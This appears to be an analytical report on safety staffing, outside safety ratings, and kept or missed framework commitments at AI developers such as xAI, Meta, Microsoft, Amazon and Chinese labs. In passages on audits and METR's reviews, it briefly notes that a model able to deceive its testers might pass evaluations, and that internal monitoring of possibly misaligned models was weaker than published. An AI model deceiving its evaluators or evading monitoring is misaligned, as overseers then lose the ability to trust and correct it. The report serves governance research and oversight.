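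Zhipu may have halved its safety staff in seven months, or it may have stopped counting the post-training team, which presumably does much more than safety. Its figure of "10+" could even mean 25. Zhipu's description of the Safety Center, which is more informative than the number, mentions immediate product safety work, such as preventing jailbreaks and building filters, but not tests for dangerous capabilities, although the question gave them as an example.

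Both figures are higher than the five to ten people that CMLKevin and Sun estimated for each of the main Chinese companies. The two sources may have counted different jobs. The Future of Life Institute says Alibaba divides safety work between the Qwen model team and the company's security team, but gives no number for either.

Meta named the two teams that signed its Muse Spark reports but gave no headcount. In the previous round, it was the only American company in the survey not to respond, according to Fortune (2025). xAI took part in that round but apparently left the question about teams blank. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek did not respond in 2026. The index doesn't cover Microsoft, Amazon, ByteDance, Moonshot or Tencent.

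In March 2026, Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson made what she called a rough estimate of safety staffing (Olson, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*). According to Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*, she counted about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4 percent, including about 200 at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. Mentat notes that the counting method is undisclosed and that "safety" could include anything from alignment research to policy.

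| Developer | Figure | Source | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About 200 | Olson, as summarised by Mentat | Full-time safety staff, undefined |
| xAI | 2 or 3 | The same | The same |
| Zhipu | 20 to 30 in December 2025; "10+" in July 2026 | The company, to the Future of Life Institute | Technical staff; different teams each time |
| Main Chinese developers | 5 to 10 each | CMLKevin and Sun | Alignment and harm reduction |
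| Meta, Microsoft, Amazon | None found | | |

OpenAI is the natural comparison for xAI because it has a known preparedness unit, but not all of the 200 people are in that unit. Preparedness was only one of eight safety subteams and projects that OpenAI listed for the Future of Life Institute in 2026. A large total also does not mean that staffing is stable or sufficient. In the July 2025 edition of its *AI Safety Index*, the institute advised OpenAI to "rebuild lost safety team capacity".

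Still, definitions alone don't easily explain such a large difference. If only a tenth of OpenAI's 200 people did the work that a framework requires, that would be 20 people, or about seven times xAI's entire safety staff by this count. The institute's July 2026 report also found "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" at xAI, though xAI did not answer the survey, which made such evidence harder to find.

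The figure for xAI may be out of date or too narrow. Three people could have produced the company's August 2026 safety results for Grok 4.6 with a lot of automation and help from colleagues, but it seems more likely that xAI had hired since March or that engineers outside the safety team ran many of the tests. If outside engineers did run them, a headcount of the safety team would understate the labour available for testing and overstate the share of it that came from people with no product to launch.

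## Outside ratings and the record of kept and missed commitments

Several groups outside the industry rate AI developers on safety, and their scores for the same company can differ widely. Most raters grade what a company has written, because they can't watch its staff at work. Some of the companies' promises have deadlines, which allow a more direct test of conduct.

### How the risk-governance indicator works

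The Future of Life Institute published an indicator of risk governance at five developers, including Meta and xAI, with the July 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index. SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management, developed the indicator's structure. The indicator has 20 criteria in six groups. Each criterion gets a percentage, each group's score is the average of its criteria, and the total is a weighted average of the group scores.

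| Group | Weight | xAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-making | 25% | 40% | 30% |
| Advice and challenge | 20% | 4% | 21% |
| Audit | 20% | 25% | 5% |
| Oversight | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Culture | 10% | 50% | 3% |
| Transparency | 5% | 45% | 33% |
| Total | 100% | 23% | 15% |

The decision-making group has four equally weighted criteria: a defined risk owner for every key risk, a management risk committee that meets regularly, a protocol for go/no-go decisions, and a procedure for escalating incidents. In that order, the scores were:

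xAI: (75 + 0 + 10 + 75) ÷ 4 = 40

Meta: (10 + 25 + 75 + 10) ÷ 4 = 30

Meta scored far higher than xAI on the go/no-go protocol, the criterion closest to sign-off. xAI still scored higher across the group of criteria, because its text on risk owners and incidents counted just as much.

xAI's 75 percent for risk owners was the highest of the five companies. Anthropic scored 25 percent, OpenAI and Meta 10, and Google DeepMind zero. Yet the only framework xAI had published by then was its February draft, which had two sentences on the subject. In them, xAI said only that it intended to designate owners, for example one for each main risk.

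xAI got the best score for risk ownership, although it had not yet said it had appointed any owners, because the indicator grades text. Its draft proposed one owner per risk, which was clearer than anything the other four companies had described. This criterion contributed 75 × 0.25 × 0.25, or about 4.7, of xAI's 23 points. xAI lost most of its points on other criteria, since the draft contained almost nothing about advisers who could challenge management and nothing about board oversight.

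xAI also scored 75 percent for a "strong speak-up culture", presumably because the draft promised anonymous reporting and protection from retaliation. Devin Kim alleges that xAI fired him two months later for raising safety concerns. The claim is unproven, but the indicator couldn't have detected the problem if it is true.

The new post of Director of Alignment and Risk in Meta's 2026 framework would raise Meta's total score only a little. In July 2025, Meta scored 10 percent for risk owners and zero for having an executive risk officer. If a grader now gave it 75 percent on both because of the new post, the first change would add about 4 points to the total and the second 2.5, bringing it to roughly 21 percent. That would still be below xAI's score for its draft, unless other parts of Meta's new framework also raised its score.

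### The same method applied to twelve frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) used SaferAI's approach to score all twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria, adding Microsoft and Amazon to the companies rated. On governance, Microsoft scored 24 percent, Amazon 22, xAI 16 and Meta 15. The median was 20 percent, although METR had found accountability provisions in all twelve documents.

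By then xAI had published its August framework, which described risk owners more vaguely, as an "approach", and its governance score was seven points lower than in July. The scores may not be strictly comparable, but the drop is consistent with the vaguer wording.

A company that copied the best governance provision from each of its peers would score 75 percent, so the low scores don't mean that the criteria are impossible to meet. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal audit. Only Anthropic documented something like an executive risk officer, but Meta created its director's post after the study, so that finding is at least partly out of date for Meta.

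Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company with detailed promises and poor follow-through would outscore one with strong internal practices and a thin document. Amazon's security score shows the effect of detail. Amazon described its security infrastructure over nearly three pages and scored 74 percent on measures to protect its models, the highest of the twelve companies. Anthropic scored 40 percent and Meta 10 percent. Amazon runs one of the world's largest cloud businesses and may well deserve first place, but a company that protected its models equally well and wrote one sentence about it would be near the bottom.

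### The July 2026 grades

In the newest edition of the Index, the Future of Life Institute still uses SaferAI's structure for frameworks but leaves the scoring to its own panel of seven experts. The experts give letter grades in six domains and can weight the indicators within each domain as they like. Risk governance no longer has its own published score and is now one of four indicators behind the grade for safety frameworks.

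The table gives the overall scores, where an A is worth 4, and the results for three of the six domains. The earlier scores come from the Future of Life Institute's December 2025 edition.

| Developer | December 2025 | July 2026 | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Governance and accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 (D+) | D+ | C- | D+ |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 1.12 | 0.88 (D-) | F | D- | F |
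| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 (D-) | F | D- | D- |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 (F) | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 (F) | F | F | F |

Anthropic came first with 2.66, or a C+.

The grades reflect Meta's 2026 framework but not xAI's. The institute collected evidence until 3 June 2026, so the panel had version 2 of Meta's framework and could have read the first Muse Spark report. For xAI, the grading sheets cite the August 2025 framework. They omit the December 2025 revision, which had been out for five months, and the version of 30 June 2026, which came out after the cutoff. Grok 4.5 and Muse Spark 1.1 also came out too late to be considered. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) lists both among July's new models.

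The June framework's effect on xAI's grade is hard to predict. The panel complained that xAI had no defined decision-making authority and no procedure linking a breached threshold to a release decision. The new text makes acceptable risk a condition for release, which partly addresses the second complaint. But xAI also dropped its two numerical limits and still doesn't identify who decides.

Some of the panel's comments on Meta concern the weaknesses in its release procedure. Reviewers noted that the board has no specified power over deployment, and the grading sheet records no internal or external audit function in the framework. The reviewers also thought Meta had weakened its earlier commitment to pause.

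On the panel's scale, an F for safety frameworks means that a company has no credible framework. None of the three Chinese developers had published one, but Zhipu and Alibaba received a D- because reviewers gave them some credit for having dedicated safety teams. This is one of the few cases where evidence about staff directly raised a grade, but the evidence was thin and the institute could not verify it.

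In the July 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute warned that it was judging Chinese companies by norms, such as self-governance and public disclosure, that matter much less in Chinese corporate culture. Since then it has given its reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation for each domain. That should make the comparison fairer, though confidential information held by regulators still can't raise a company's score.

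Companies that answer the institute's survey can get credit in the Index for documents they haven't published. Meta ignored the previous survey but answered this one and shared details of its whistleblowing policy, while xAI stopped answering. Part of the change in their ranking may therefore reflect how willing each was to talk to the institute.

The Index also isn't neutral about policy. One of its 37 indicators is whether a company endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit developing superintelligence, and some panel members hold strong views on the industry. In the Future of Life Institute's summary of the edition, reviewer David Krueger calls the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous". A different panel might have been more lenient with a company in the middle of the table, though that doesn't make the grades wrong.

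### Other scorecards

Microsoft's scores vary widely depending on what is being assessed. It received 18 percent overall from Stelling and colleagues, 3 percent from AI Lab Watch (2025), and at least 60 percent in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025).

AI Lab Watch, a scorecard of safety practices, gave Anthropic only 27 percent in July 2025. Meta got 5 percent, xAI 3 percent and DeepSeek 1 percent. Risk assessment made up more than a quarter of the score, and Meta, Microsoft and xAI each got 1 percent on it, while DeepSeek got zero. Nearly every company scored below 10 percent on preparing for extreme security threats and for models that scheme against their developers. These scores predate Meta's preparedness reports and Grok's first safety report.

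The study of the White House commitments is closer to a test of conduct, because it scored companies on what they had publicly done to fulfil the promises they made in 2023. OpenAI came first with 83 percent and Apple last with 13 percent. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon each scored at least 60 percent and were among the top six, all of which were members of the Frontier Model Forum.

That is much more favorable than the other ratings, but the promises were often so vague that it was unclear what would satisfy them. The White House also created no mechanism to monitor the companies or tell the public what they had done. A high score shows that a company had publicly met much of the criteria in the study's rubric, but it shows little about who tests its models for catastrophic risks, or how well.

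### Promised dates and actual dates

Whether a developer met a date is easier to judge than how good its governance is. The table compares the main promises by these developers that had a deadline or were tied to a launch.

| Promise | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul signatories: publish a framework before the next summit | February 2025 | Meta, Microsoft and Amazon did; xAI published a draft; Zhipu had published none by June 2026 |
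| xAI: update the draft "within three months" | May 2025 | 20 August 2025 |
| xAI: share benchmark results "upon new major releases" | Grok 4, July 2025 | 20 August 2025 |
| Amazon: publish safety information "in connection with" a launch | Nova 2 Lite, 2 December 2025 | Evaluation paper in January 2026 |
| Amazon: revisit the framework at least annually | February 2026 | Unclear |
| Meta: publish a report "in a timely manner" | Muse Spark, 8 April 2026 | 28 April 2026 |
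| The same | Muse Spark 1.1, 9 July 2026 | 9 July 2026 |
| The same | Muse Wonder, October 2026 | Model card at launch; full report promised "soon" |
| Microsoft: publish a model's risk classification | MAI-Thinking-1, 2026 | None in the report or model card; the framework may not apply |

Zhipu's failure is the clearest. Sixteen months after the deadline, the Future of Life Institute still found no framework from the company. Stelling and colleagues list five other signatories that had not published one, including the French developer Mistral.

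xAI missed its own deadline by about three months, and the delay mattered because it launched Grok 4 in the meantime. xAI had written the draft for future models "not currently in development". Grok 4 came out only five months later, so it was probably already in development and outside the draft's scope. If so, xAI had no published framework that applied to its most important model until 20 August, when it released the final framework and the Grok 4 safety report together. The report came about six weeks after the launch.

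Stelling and colleagues cite Grok 4 as an example of a company not following through on its commitments. This describes xAI's conduct fairly, but the commitment was weaker than they suggest. The draft listed benchmark results among the information xAI "may publish", and only to a "relevant" audience rather than the public. xAI could therefore argue that it broke no promise, which is a good reason to distrust promises worded this way.

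They also point out that Grok 4 exceeded the draft's suggested thresholds for hacking ability, and that the final framework no longer contained those thresholds. The numbers had only ever been examples, such as 30 percent on the Cybench hacking challenges, but it is still uncomfortable that xAI released a model above them and then published a framework without them.

The record has since improved for at least one model. Grok 4.6 came out on 12 August 2026 and its far more detailed safety report appeared the same month, so the gap was at most 19 days. It is unclear how soon reports followed the launches of Grok 4 Fast, Grok 4.1, Grok 4.20 and Grok 4.5, so these two cases don't establish a trend.

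Muse Spark was Meta's first test under its new framework, and Meta published the full report 20 days after launch. Meta had set no deadline in days, so whether that was "timely" is a matter of opinion. The launch-day post did include some results, including the refusal rate on biological weapons and Apollo Research's finding (Kahn, 2026, *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*).

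The 20-day delay may have left outside experts without the full evidence until much of the rollout had begun, because Meta planned to bring Muse Spark to WhatsApp, Instagram, Facebook and its smart glasses within weeks. California requires large developers to publish their reports before or at deployment, but only for models above its computing threshold. It is unclear whether the law covered Muse Spark, which Meta described as "small and fast by design". Meta published the report on Muse Spark 1.1 on launch day, which suggests that it could have avoided the earlier delay.

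An older case gives another reason to check which model a published result describes. Kahn recalls that Meta later admitted using special unreleased versions of Llama 4, released in April 2025, to boost its benchmark scores. Those benchmarks measured performance rather than safety, and Meta has since rebuilt its AI organisation. But a safety report has the same weakness if nobody outside the company can confirm that staff tested the model people are using.

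Amazon took at least a month to publish its evaluation of Nova 2 Lite. This would be hard to call a breach, because Amazon's wording, "in connection with" a launch, is even looser than Meta's "timely". Only companies that set firm deadlines can clearly miss them, so xAI's record in this table is worse than it would have been if it had promised its update without a date.

A company can also rewrite a promise before anyone tests it. xAI, for example, dropped its numerical limits, so no future Grok model can breach them. Stelling and colleagues don't recommend a particular threshold, but they point out that unless a company explains what it changed and why, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible adaptation from a weaker commitment.

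### Penalties and replies

Since January 2026, a company that breaks its framework can also be breaking California law. Stelling and colleagues report that the maximum fine is $1 million per violation and that it remains legally unclear what counts as one. That maximum is less than 0.01% of the $14.3 billion that Kahn reports Meta paid for its stake in Scale AI, the deal that brought Alexandr Wang to the company. Bad publicity or a court's demand for internal records would probably worry Meta more.

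The frameworks' vague wording would make a case difficult. To penalise Meta for a late report, California would have to show that the law covered the model or that 20 days wasn't "timely". To penalise xAI for releasing a model with unacceptable risk, it would need to know what xAI considers acceptable.

It is unclear whether anyone has filed a complaint against these developers under the new California law, or whether the EU's AI Office has opened a case since its powers began in August. Neither of the two lawsuits involving xAI appears to be based on these laws.

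The companies' replies to their grades are also unclear. The institute's survey let them correct the record before they were graded, and xAI could have used it to name its risk owners, or at least to say how many it had. Its silence left the panel with little besides an old framework and the Grok reports, though it does not prove that xAI has no risk owners.

### Promises that outsiders cannot check

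Anyone can check whether a report exists and when it appeared. The promises about who does the work are mostly different, because the evidence stays inside the company. For example:

- Meta promises that the Chief AI Officer will give the Director of Alignment and Risk enough people, money and computing power. Checking this would take the team's budget and its record of refused requests.
- Microsoft promises that experts who are independent of a model's developers will decide when to involve outside testers. An outsider would need to know who those experts are and whom they report to.
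- Amazon promises that evaluators will alert three senior offices when a model crosses a threshold. If no such alert becomes public, either no model has crossed one or the company has kept the matter to itself.
- xAI promises legal and compliance reviews of its risk management, but hasn't published the results of any.
- DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba signed a Chinese industry pledge to "designate a leader responsible for AI security and safety". They could satisfy outsiders on this point by publishing a name.

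Promises to protect employees who report problems are slightly easier to check, because broken ones sometimes end up in court or the press. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers marked Meta down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and for other cases of suppressing dissent. The institute's summary doesn't tie these cases to the staff who test models, but they give a tester at Meta some reason to hesitate before relying on the framework's promise of protection.

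Outside testers can fill some of the gaps, but they depend on the company's cooperation. Stelling and colleagues found that none of the twelve frameworks included a commitment not to interfere with external evaluators' findings. If a tester's contract lets the company edit or withhold results, the testing provides little reassurance about anything the company would prefer to hide.

An auditor with access to internal records could check most of the promises in the list. Illinois has gone further than California by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to examine their compliance. The Future of Life Institute includes the Illinois law, SB 315, among state laws that are in force or due to take effect. Such an auditor could ask Amazon for the evaluators' messages to the three offices, and could start at xAI by asking for a list of the risk owners.

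## How far thin evidence about staff lowers a framework's credibility

A practical measure of a framework's credibility is the chance that it would stop or delay a release when its terms require it. Credibility in this sense is separate from how strict those terms are. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays a complaint by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the AI companies, that version 3 of Anthropic's policy dropped the company's promise to slow down or stop on its own if it can't show that the risk is under control. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends the change as necessary flexibility. Whoever is right, such a change can weaken a framework without making it less credible, because its terms then require a halt less often.

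The sceptical argument about staff has three premises:

1. A framework will stop a release when it should only if competent staff assess the model, somebody has the authority to delay it, and those who judge the risk are independent of those who gain from the launch.
2. There is little public evidence that Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI or the Chinese developers meet these conditions.
3. Where there is little evidence that a company meets the conditions, confidence that it does should be low.

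If all three are true, confidence in the frameworks should be low as well.

### Do frameworks need competence, authority and independence?

Competence is the easiest condition to defend. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) gives four reasons why a developer's evaluations may mislead. Staff may never test for a certain ability, laboratory results may not carry over to the real world, and the people who test a model are often the people who built it. Most tests also record what a model does without explaining why, so a model that could deceive its testers might pass. Software won't catch these problems by itself. At Harrier's maker, an engineer had to read the transcripts to discover that a figure of 40 percent should have been 60 percent.

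A company doesn't need to employ all the experts itself. It can hire outside testers, and it can settle much of the judgement in advance. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) recommends pairing each threshold for a model's abilities with one for its safeguards. In its fictional example, a model that scores 60 percent on the Cybench hacking test triggers a specific level of security, chosen to keep the yearly risk of major economic damage below 1 percent. The paper recommends that developers do most of this work before the final training run, when no release deadline is near. A junior employee could then tell whether the security was required. Someone still has to justify the 60 percent threshold, and the paper acknowledges that linking scores to risks in this way remains difficult.

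Research on risk roles gives less support to the popular idea that a safety team should have a veto. In the Three Lines Model, the current version of the three lines of defence, the people who build and sell a product are ultimately responsible for its risks. Campos and colleagues also leave decisions to the senior managers who own the risks. The chief risk officer they propose runs the process but must not own a risk, so that no one both advises on a decision and makes it.

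By this standard, it is normal for the head of Meta's lab to decide on a release. The weakness is that the risk director reports to the same person and has no defined route to the board. The premise should therefore change slightly to say that someone must be able to delay a launch, and that a person who disagrees with the decision must be able to appeal to someone more senior.

Independence matters because a pause is so expensive. Schuett argues that the people involved have strong incentives to conclude that their safeguards are adequate, and may end up treating the process as a formality. According to Campos and colleagues, managers at each level also have reasons to pass on good news, so leadership may learn only a small fraction of what it needs to know.

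Suppose, for illustration, that a worrying test result has to pass through three managers, each of whom passes on 80 percent of such results. It reaches the top in only 51 percent of cases, even though nobody has lied. If an auditor who reports directly to the board also independently picks up 80 percent of such results, the chance that the leadership or the board hears of the problem rises to about 90 percent.

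Companies have selfish reasons to avoid a bad launch. Schuett recalls that Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. But investors noticed those mistakes at once. If a model helps someone build a weapon two years after its release, most of the harm falls on other people, and the executive who approved it may have left the job.

All this research relies heavily on analogy. Schuett cites studies that associate internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention, but they all come from other industries, and he suggests studying the question once an AI developer has set up an internal audit function. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) leaves out risk governance to keep the review's scope manageable. The analogy is most convincing for independence, because AI executives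 face much the same temptations as bankers, and weaker for the exact arrangement of officers and committees.

### Is there really so little evidence?

The second premise is right about headcounts and mostly right about independence, but it is too sweeping about authority, since Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all say something about who makes decisions.

Schuett's article also shows why the absence of public evidence calls for caution. The article, which discusses OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, concludes that the leading developers did not seem to have a chief risk officer, a board risk committee or an internal audit function. Outsiders know these three companies for their safety teams, so a developer can have a visible preparedness unit without much of the structure that risk specialists recommend. Schuett adds in a footnote that the judgement relies on public information and that the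 companies may have such structures in private or under other names. The same caveat applies to every developer discussed here.

*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022), an earlier article by Schuett, observes that most big technology companies already have internal audit teams, though these often neglect the risks that AI poses to society. Medium-sized research labs usually have no such team. Microsoft or Amazon could therefore train a few of their existing auditors in AI, while a start-up such as Moonshot would probably have to create an audit team. Either would take time, because few people know both auditing and AI.

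Meta has also let outsiders look at its internal use of AI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of the risks from misaligned AI agents working inside developers. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. Somebody at Meta must have arranged access and answered questions, which is modest evidence that Meta has staff who can do this work. It is unclear whether METR invited Microsoft, Amazon or xAI.

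### How much silence reveals

The third premise is that missing evidence about staff lowers a framework's credibility, but how much it should lower it depends on how often a well-staffed company would also say nothing about its staff. The numbers in this part are illustrative and don't come from data on real companies.

Imagine 200 developers, of which half are well staffed for framework work and half are not. Before learning anything else about one of them, an outsider should put the chance of good staffing at 50 percent. No rule requires disclosure. Among the well-staffed companies, 60 percent stay silent anyway, perhaps because their lawyers prefer it or because they don't want rivals to recruit their biologists. Among the poorly staffed ones, 95 percent stay silent. That makes 60 silent companies with good staffing and 95 without:

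60 ÷ (60 + 95) ≈ 39%

A company's silence about its staff lowers the estimated chance of good staffing from 50 to about 39 percent. That drop is far too small to conclude that the company has nobody administering its framework.

If a law required disclosure, only 10 percent of the well-staffed companies might stay silent, while the poorly staffed ones would still have something to hide:

10 ÷ (10 + 95) ≈ 10%

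The same silence now lowers the chance to about 10 percent. What changed is the rule, which took away the innocent explanations.

Staffing is only one influence on credibility. Suppose a framework would stop 60 percent of the releases it should at a well-staffed company and 20 percent at a poorly staffed one. An outsider who knows nothing about a company's staffing, and treats the two cases as equally likely, should put its framework's credibility at 40 percent. That figure falls to 35 percent if the company says nothing about staffing when disclosure is voluntary, and to 24 percent if its silence breaches a disclosure law. A reader who thinks staffing matters more than this can widen the gap between 60 and 20, and silence will lower the figure by more.

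Omissions in several documents count as separate evidence only if they are independent. If a framework, a safety report and a job advertisement independently failed to identify the testers, applying the first calculation three times would correctly give 20 percent. But one lawyer's decision never to name staff in public could explain all three omissions, in which case the right answer is still 39 percent.

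Disclosure is weaker evidence of good staffing when poorly staffed companies can easily disclose the same thing. In the first example, 40 well-staffed companies and 5 poorly staffed ones disclose something, so disclosure raises the probability that a company is well staffed to 89 percent. If 30 of the poorly staffed companies can announce a "preparedness team" by renaming a department, disclosure raises it only to 57 percent. A team's name is therefore weak evidence unless the company also publishes something harder to fake, such as a detailed evaluation of a dangerous capability.

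### Applying this to the law

No American or European law requires developers to publish a headcount or their testers' names, so omitting them is voluntary, and the 39 percent calculation is the closer guide to how far the omission lowers a framework's credibility. The public omission hardly matters to officials at the EU's AI Office, who receive the signatories' frameworks unredacted.

California requires large developers to describe their internal governance practices in their frameworks, so failing to identify who makes decisions is stronger evidence of poor staffing than omitting a headcount. It is weaker evidence than in the 10 percent example, because a cautious legal department might repeat the statute's words even if the staff are good. If 35 of the 100 well-staffed companies and 95 of the others were this vague, a vague company would have a 27 percent chance of being well staffed.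 A reader of xAI's framework who knows nothing else about the company is in roughly this position.

Chinese officials collect information about AI developers' staff, but the companies rarely publish it. If 90 percent of well-staffed Chinese developers and 97 percent of poorly staffed ones were silent about staff, a developer's silence would lower the estimated chance that it is well staffed only from 50 to 48 percent. More direct evidence, such as evaluations that skip dangerous abilities, is a better reason to doubt these companies' preparations. Zhipu is a partial exception because of the promise it made in Seoul.

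### Audit departments, launch reviews and named units

Defenders of the large companies can argue that ordinary corporate controts may constrain a company more than a specialised unit would. An engineer at Microsoft or Meta can't ship a product without passing a review, and the habit of waiting for approval took years to build. A small preparedness team may have to argue for time in the schedule at every launch. Internal auditors can also report directly to the board, which most safety researchers can't. Schuett suggests that auditors could receive complaints from whistleblowers too, which would help an employee whose complaint is about the officers in charge.

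This reply is partly right. Such controls are a good way to check whether people followed a procedure. An ordinary auditor could catch the outdated filter at Harrier's maker, because filters have version numbers, but would probably not notice that the biology questions were too easy. Campos and colleagues acknowledge that internal audit teams may lack technical expertise and recommend using outside specialists as well.

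Schuett also says that senior managers can gain informal influence over auditors who are supposed to be independent of them, and that audits cause friction. OpenAI spent six months on safety research and testing before it released GPT-4, and Schuett thinks auditors would plausibly have found flaws that added weeks or months. A developer that releases a new model every month or two would have to slow down or have auditors check its work after release. An audit after release can improve the next assessment, but the developer can't recall a model whose weights are public.

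A second reply is that a named unit guarantees less than it seems to. Executives can overrule its members, cut their budget, move them to other work or rewrite the framework. Even a well-staffed company can overlook a basic safeguard. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's filters against biological weapons were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months.

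Anthropic disclosed this itself, and a company without capable staff might never have discovered the gap or counted the exchanges. So although the disclosure reveals a weakness in the safeguards, it reflects fairly well on the people checking them. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* treats the company's willingness to publish alarming facts as a good sign, provided it didn't leave out the worst ones. If critics treated every such admission as proof of incompetence, other developers would have another reason not to disclose their own problems.

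Developers behind the frontier arguably need fewer staff. If a rival's stronger model has been available for months without causing a disaster, a weaker model is unlikely to cause one. For a closed model that trails in every area, a small team may be enough.

The argument fails for a model that is weaker overall but excels at biology or hacking. It also fails for a model with public weights, which lacks the filters and monitoring that may have kept a stronger closed rival harmless. Several of the developers thought to trail the leaders publish their weights. A company six months behind also needs a capable team within six months, and hiring virologists takes time.

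### What METR found at Anthropic

Even much fuller disclosure would not settle how credible a framework is. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has separate sections on how the company monitors its own use of AI, how it reviews a model before employees may use it, and where its argument might be wrong. None of the developers covered here has published anything as thorough about its internal risks.

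In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, three METR researchers (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) compared this argument with the internal version of the report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that misaligned models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave much less credit to the safeguards and alignment training, and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

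Their finding about the withheld material is the most relevant to staff. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic need not have meant to mislead anyone, since a company can have good security reasons for withholding an example of a monitoring failure. But a careful outsider with only the published text would still have trusted the monitoring too much.

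The terms of the review let Anthropic veto its publication or redact any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues kept their conclusions. They describe the review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from the internal report, so they may have missed problems that its writers had also missed.

Access improved soon afterwards. From 15 October, six METR staff could use Anthropic's internal tools and systems almost as freely as the company's own risk assessment team, and Anthropic gave up its veto over what they publish about risk, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. The result was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how far AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence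 METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help competitors. Readers therefore still can't check the reasoning and have to trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's, which is an improvement because METR has no product to launch.

METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to put it together. In its related *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. If capable people with extensive access can't be sure whether a company has reached its own threshold, outsiders can't learn from a list of employees whether the framework worked.

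Disclosure still lets outsiders challenge a company's conclusions. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and expected the company to change the public text. Outsiders could not challenge xAI's risk tiers or DeepSeek's unpublished tests in the same way, because neither company has published enough about them.

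### The developers and the six steps

The table shows what is publicly known about who is responsible for each step of assessing catastrophic risk. "Named" means that a public document or press report identifies the person, office or team. "Described" means that a company says people do the work without identifying them, or puts an officer in general charge without assigning the step. Otherwise the entry is "undisclosed". General safety and ethics teams count only if they are known to do the step, so Zhipu's Safety Center and Alibaba's ethics committee don't. The entries measure disclosure, not independence, so a company could have six "named" entries even if everyone named reports to the head of product.

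| Developer | Coverage | Testing | Pre-mitigation rating | Residual risk and sign-off | Checking | Publishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Described | Named | Named | Named | Described | Named |
| Microsoft | Undisclosed | Described | Undisclosed | Described | Named | Undisclosed |
| Amazon | Undisclosed | Named, for Nova only | Named, for Nova only | Described | Described | Named, for Nova only |
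| xAI | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Described | Undisclosed |
| ByteDance | Undisclosed | Named | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Tencent, Zhipu | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
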